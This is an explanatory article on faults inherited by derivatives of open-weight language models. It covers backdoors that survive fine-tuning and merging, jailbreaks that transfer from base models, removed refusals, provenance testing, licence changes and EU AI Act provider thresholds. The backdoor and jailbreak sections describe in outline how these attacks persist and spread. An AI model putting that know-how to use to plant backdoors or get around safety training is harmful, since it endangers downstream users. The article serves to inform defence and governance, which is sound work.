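A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Someone who downloads a model might hope that fine-tuning will erase any backdoor, since it changes many weights and uses examples that don't contain the trigger.

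In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether backdoors survive fine-tuning in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They planted backdoors, then fine-tuned each model as an unsuspecting user might, first on clean examples of the task the backdoor targeted and then on tasks from other fields.

Common types of backdoor lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of further training, while one the researchers designed to last kept more than 99%. In one comparison, clean training to judge the sentiment of text cut a common backdoor's success rate from 100% to 70%, but the durable one still worked every time. Training methods that help a model remember its earlier skills also helped the backdoor survive.

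The experiment shows that a user can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how common backdoors are in public models, because the researchers planted these themselves.

Averaging shrinks each parent's changes, but *Merge Hijacking* (2025) warns that a merged language model may still inherit a backdoor from a single malicious parent. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack in which one compromised parent was enough to compromise the whole merge. Someone who merges eight downloaded models therefore has to trust all of their publishers.

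### Shared weaknesses and lost safeguards

Derivatives also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around that training. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a fine-tune's base model worked significantly better against the fine-tune than those developed on unrelated models. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found a similar pattern among merges, even when every parent had safety training. Its jailbreaks were much less effective against merges made from a different base.

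Thousands of derivatives with different names and publishers may therefore share one weakness. This matters more now that most new derivatives of language models come from one family, Qwen. Alibaba could train a weakness out of its next Qwen model, but that wouldn't protect existing derivatives.

An inherited slant can also partly survive deliberate retraining, as the censorship in R1 1776's Chinese answers apparently did.

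Other derivatives lose protections that the original had. Some publishers remove a model's refusals on purpose, and training a model for an unrelated job can accidentally weaken its safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines both kinds of loss in 14 models with 1 to 2 billion weights each, including fine-tunes for programming and cybersecurity. The researchers picked well-documented fine-tunes of widely adapted base models, so their sample can't show how common these losses are across Hugging Face.

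One proposal is a patch that someone can apply to a finished fine-tune without retraining it. The patch is meant for organisations that don't have a full record of how a model was made and must decide whether to use, block or repair it. The original developer can't make that decision for them, or recall a version whose safeguards someone has removed.

### Finding a model's ancestors

A developer who wants to warn people about a fault first has to find the models that inherited it. The main evidence is the parent label that publishers can add on Hugging Face. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, only 22.2% of the flagged models had one. The rest presumably include some original models with no parent to name, and the labels alone can't distinguish these from derivatives whose publishers left the label out. The count of 419 fine-tunes is therefore a minimum.

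Model cards can fill some of the gaps, but Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models on the site had one. Cards were much more common among models in a known family, so they are less helpful for finding the relatives of a model with no label.

When two models' weights are public, people can compare them directly to see whether the models are related. In Mukherjee and colleagues' measurements, fine-tuning left at least 6% of the weights practically unchanged. Two separately trained models would probably agree that closely on fewer than 1% of their weights, so a much higher figure is strong evidence that the models are related. The comparison doesn't show which model came first, and compression or merging makes it harder.

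*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs, so it can also work on a model that a company offers as an online service. The tester gives the same inputs to the suspected parent and child and counts how often their outputs match. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, because some fine-tunes change a model far more than others, so the tester also compares the suspected child with several unrelated models.

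If a suspected parent and child model agree on 620 of 1,000 inputs, while the closest unrelated model agrees with the child on 450, the child probably descends from the suspected parent, because chance would rarely produce such a large gap. If the figures were 460 and 450, the result would be inconclusive, so a heavily retrained descendant could go undetected. A model trained on another model's answers might closely resemble it without containing any of its weights.

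### Licences that change along the way

A derivative can carry the wrong licence as well as an inherited fault. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent-derivative pairs. In 14.98% of them (about 48,000), the licences differed.

The changes tended to go from restrictive licences to standard open ones. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84% of the changes followed, with the restrictive Gemma and Llama licences mostly near the start and standard open licences mostly near the end. The Gemma licence in their data requires people who pass on a derivative to include a copy of its terms, and it bans some uses, such as sexual chatbots. When a derivative of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Other publishers took models that were free only for non-commercial use and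 released derivatives under the MIT licence, which allows people to sell them.

Some of these changes may be legitimate, for instance if a company relicenses its own work or the original terms permit it. But a publisher can't normally grant rights it doesn't have. A company that builds a product on a derivative labelled "MIT" could still face a claim from the base model's developer, although the outcome is hard to predict because it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights.

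Laufer and colleagues think the pattern shows that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain part of it, since many publishers put little effort into documentation. Either way, the label on a derivative is poor evidence of what its users are allowed to do.

### Who answers for a modified model in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which usually means the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

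The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't legally binding, treat the modifier as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

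A modifier who passes that threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the additional duties for such models.

In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure and stated that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In later answers, the Commission's AI Office also considers who controls the resulting system, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

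To see how high the threshold is, take a model with 32 billion weights trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. A common estimate of the computing is six operations per weight per token:

6 × 32 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 10²⁴. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes every weight on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Processing those 300 million tokens takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The costs below assume a processor that does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

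| | Operations | Cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 3 × 10²⁴ | $4.2 million |
| Threshold for becoming a provider | 10²⁴ | $1.4 million |
| The clinic's fine-tune | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |

The clinic would have to do about 17,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk. In this example, the fixed threshold would be 30 times lower, though still hundreds of times more than the clinic used. The systemic-risk figure comes from the Act's threshold for such models, which Bertuzzi (2026) describes as outdated in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. As of April, the Commission had not committed to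 changing it.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

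### What the one-third threshold misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model changes. DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5 32B was far better at mathematics than Alibaba's, though the modification almost certainly used far less than a third of the computing used for the original training. Merging models uses almost no training. Removing a model's refusals can greatly change how dangerous it is without coming near the one-third threshold. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, raised a similar objection when the guidelines came out.

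The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle still decide that a modification that used little compute was significant. But the Commission presents the figure more like a firm rule in its FAQ, and it accepts in the guidelines that few modifications currently qualify.

The law firm Orrick found that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a model modified below the threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick takes this to imply that the original provider remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. Yet modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed, so the provider may not know that the derivative exists. The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications count together.

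In the example of the unsafe medicine, the teacher, the clinic, the hobbyist and the person who compressed the merge would fall far below the threshold, so the provider rules wouldn't require any of them to document their changes or pass on the correction. Other parts of the Act might apply to the clinic if it built the model into a medical product, since the Act has separate rules for AI systems. The hobbyist might not be covered at all, because the Act's definition of putting a model on the market refers to commercial activity.

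The exemption for open-source models leaves another gap. Unless a model poses systemic risk, a provider that releases it under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators and downstream companies would otherwise receive. The provider still has to publish the summary of its training content. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) argues that the EU should have demanded more openness about datasets in return for the exemption. A fuller account of the data could help the owner of a fine-tune work out whether a fault came from the base model.

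Orrick suggests that developers use contracts to make modifiers report their changes and supply documentation. That is practical for a company with a few paying customers, but a developer of open weights often doesn't know who has downloaded them. A developer that imposes such terms could also lose its exemption, which depends on letting people use, modify and distribute the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but a duty to report every fine-tune may not qualify.
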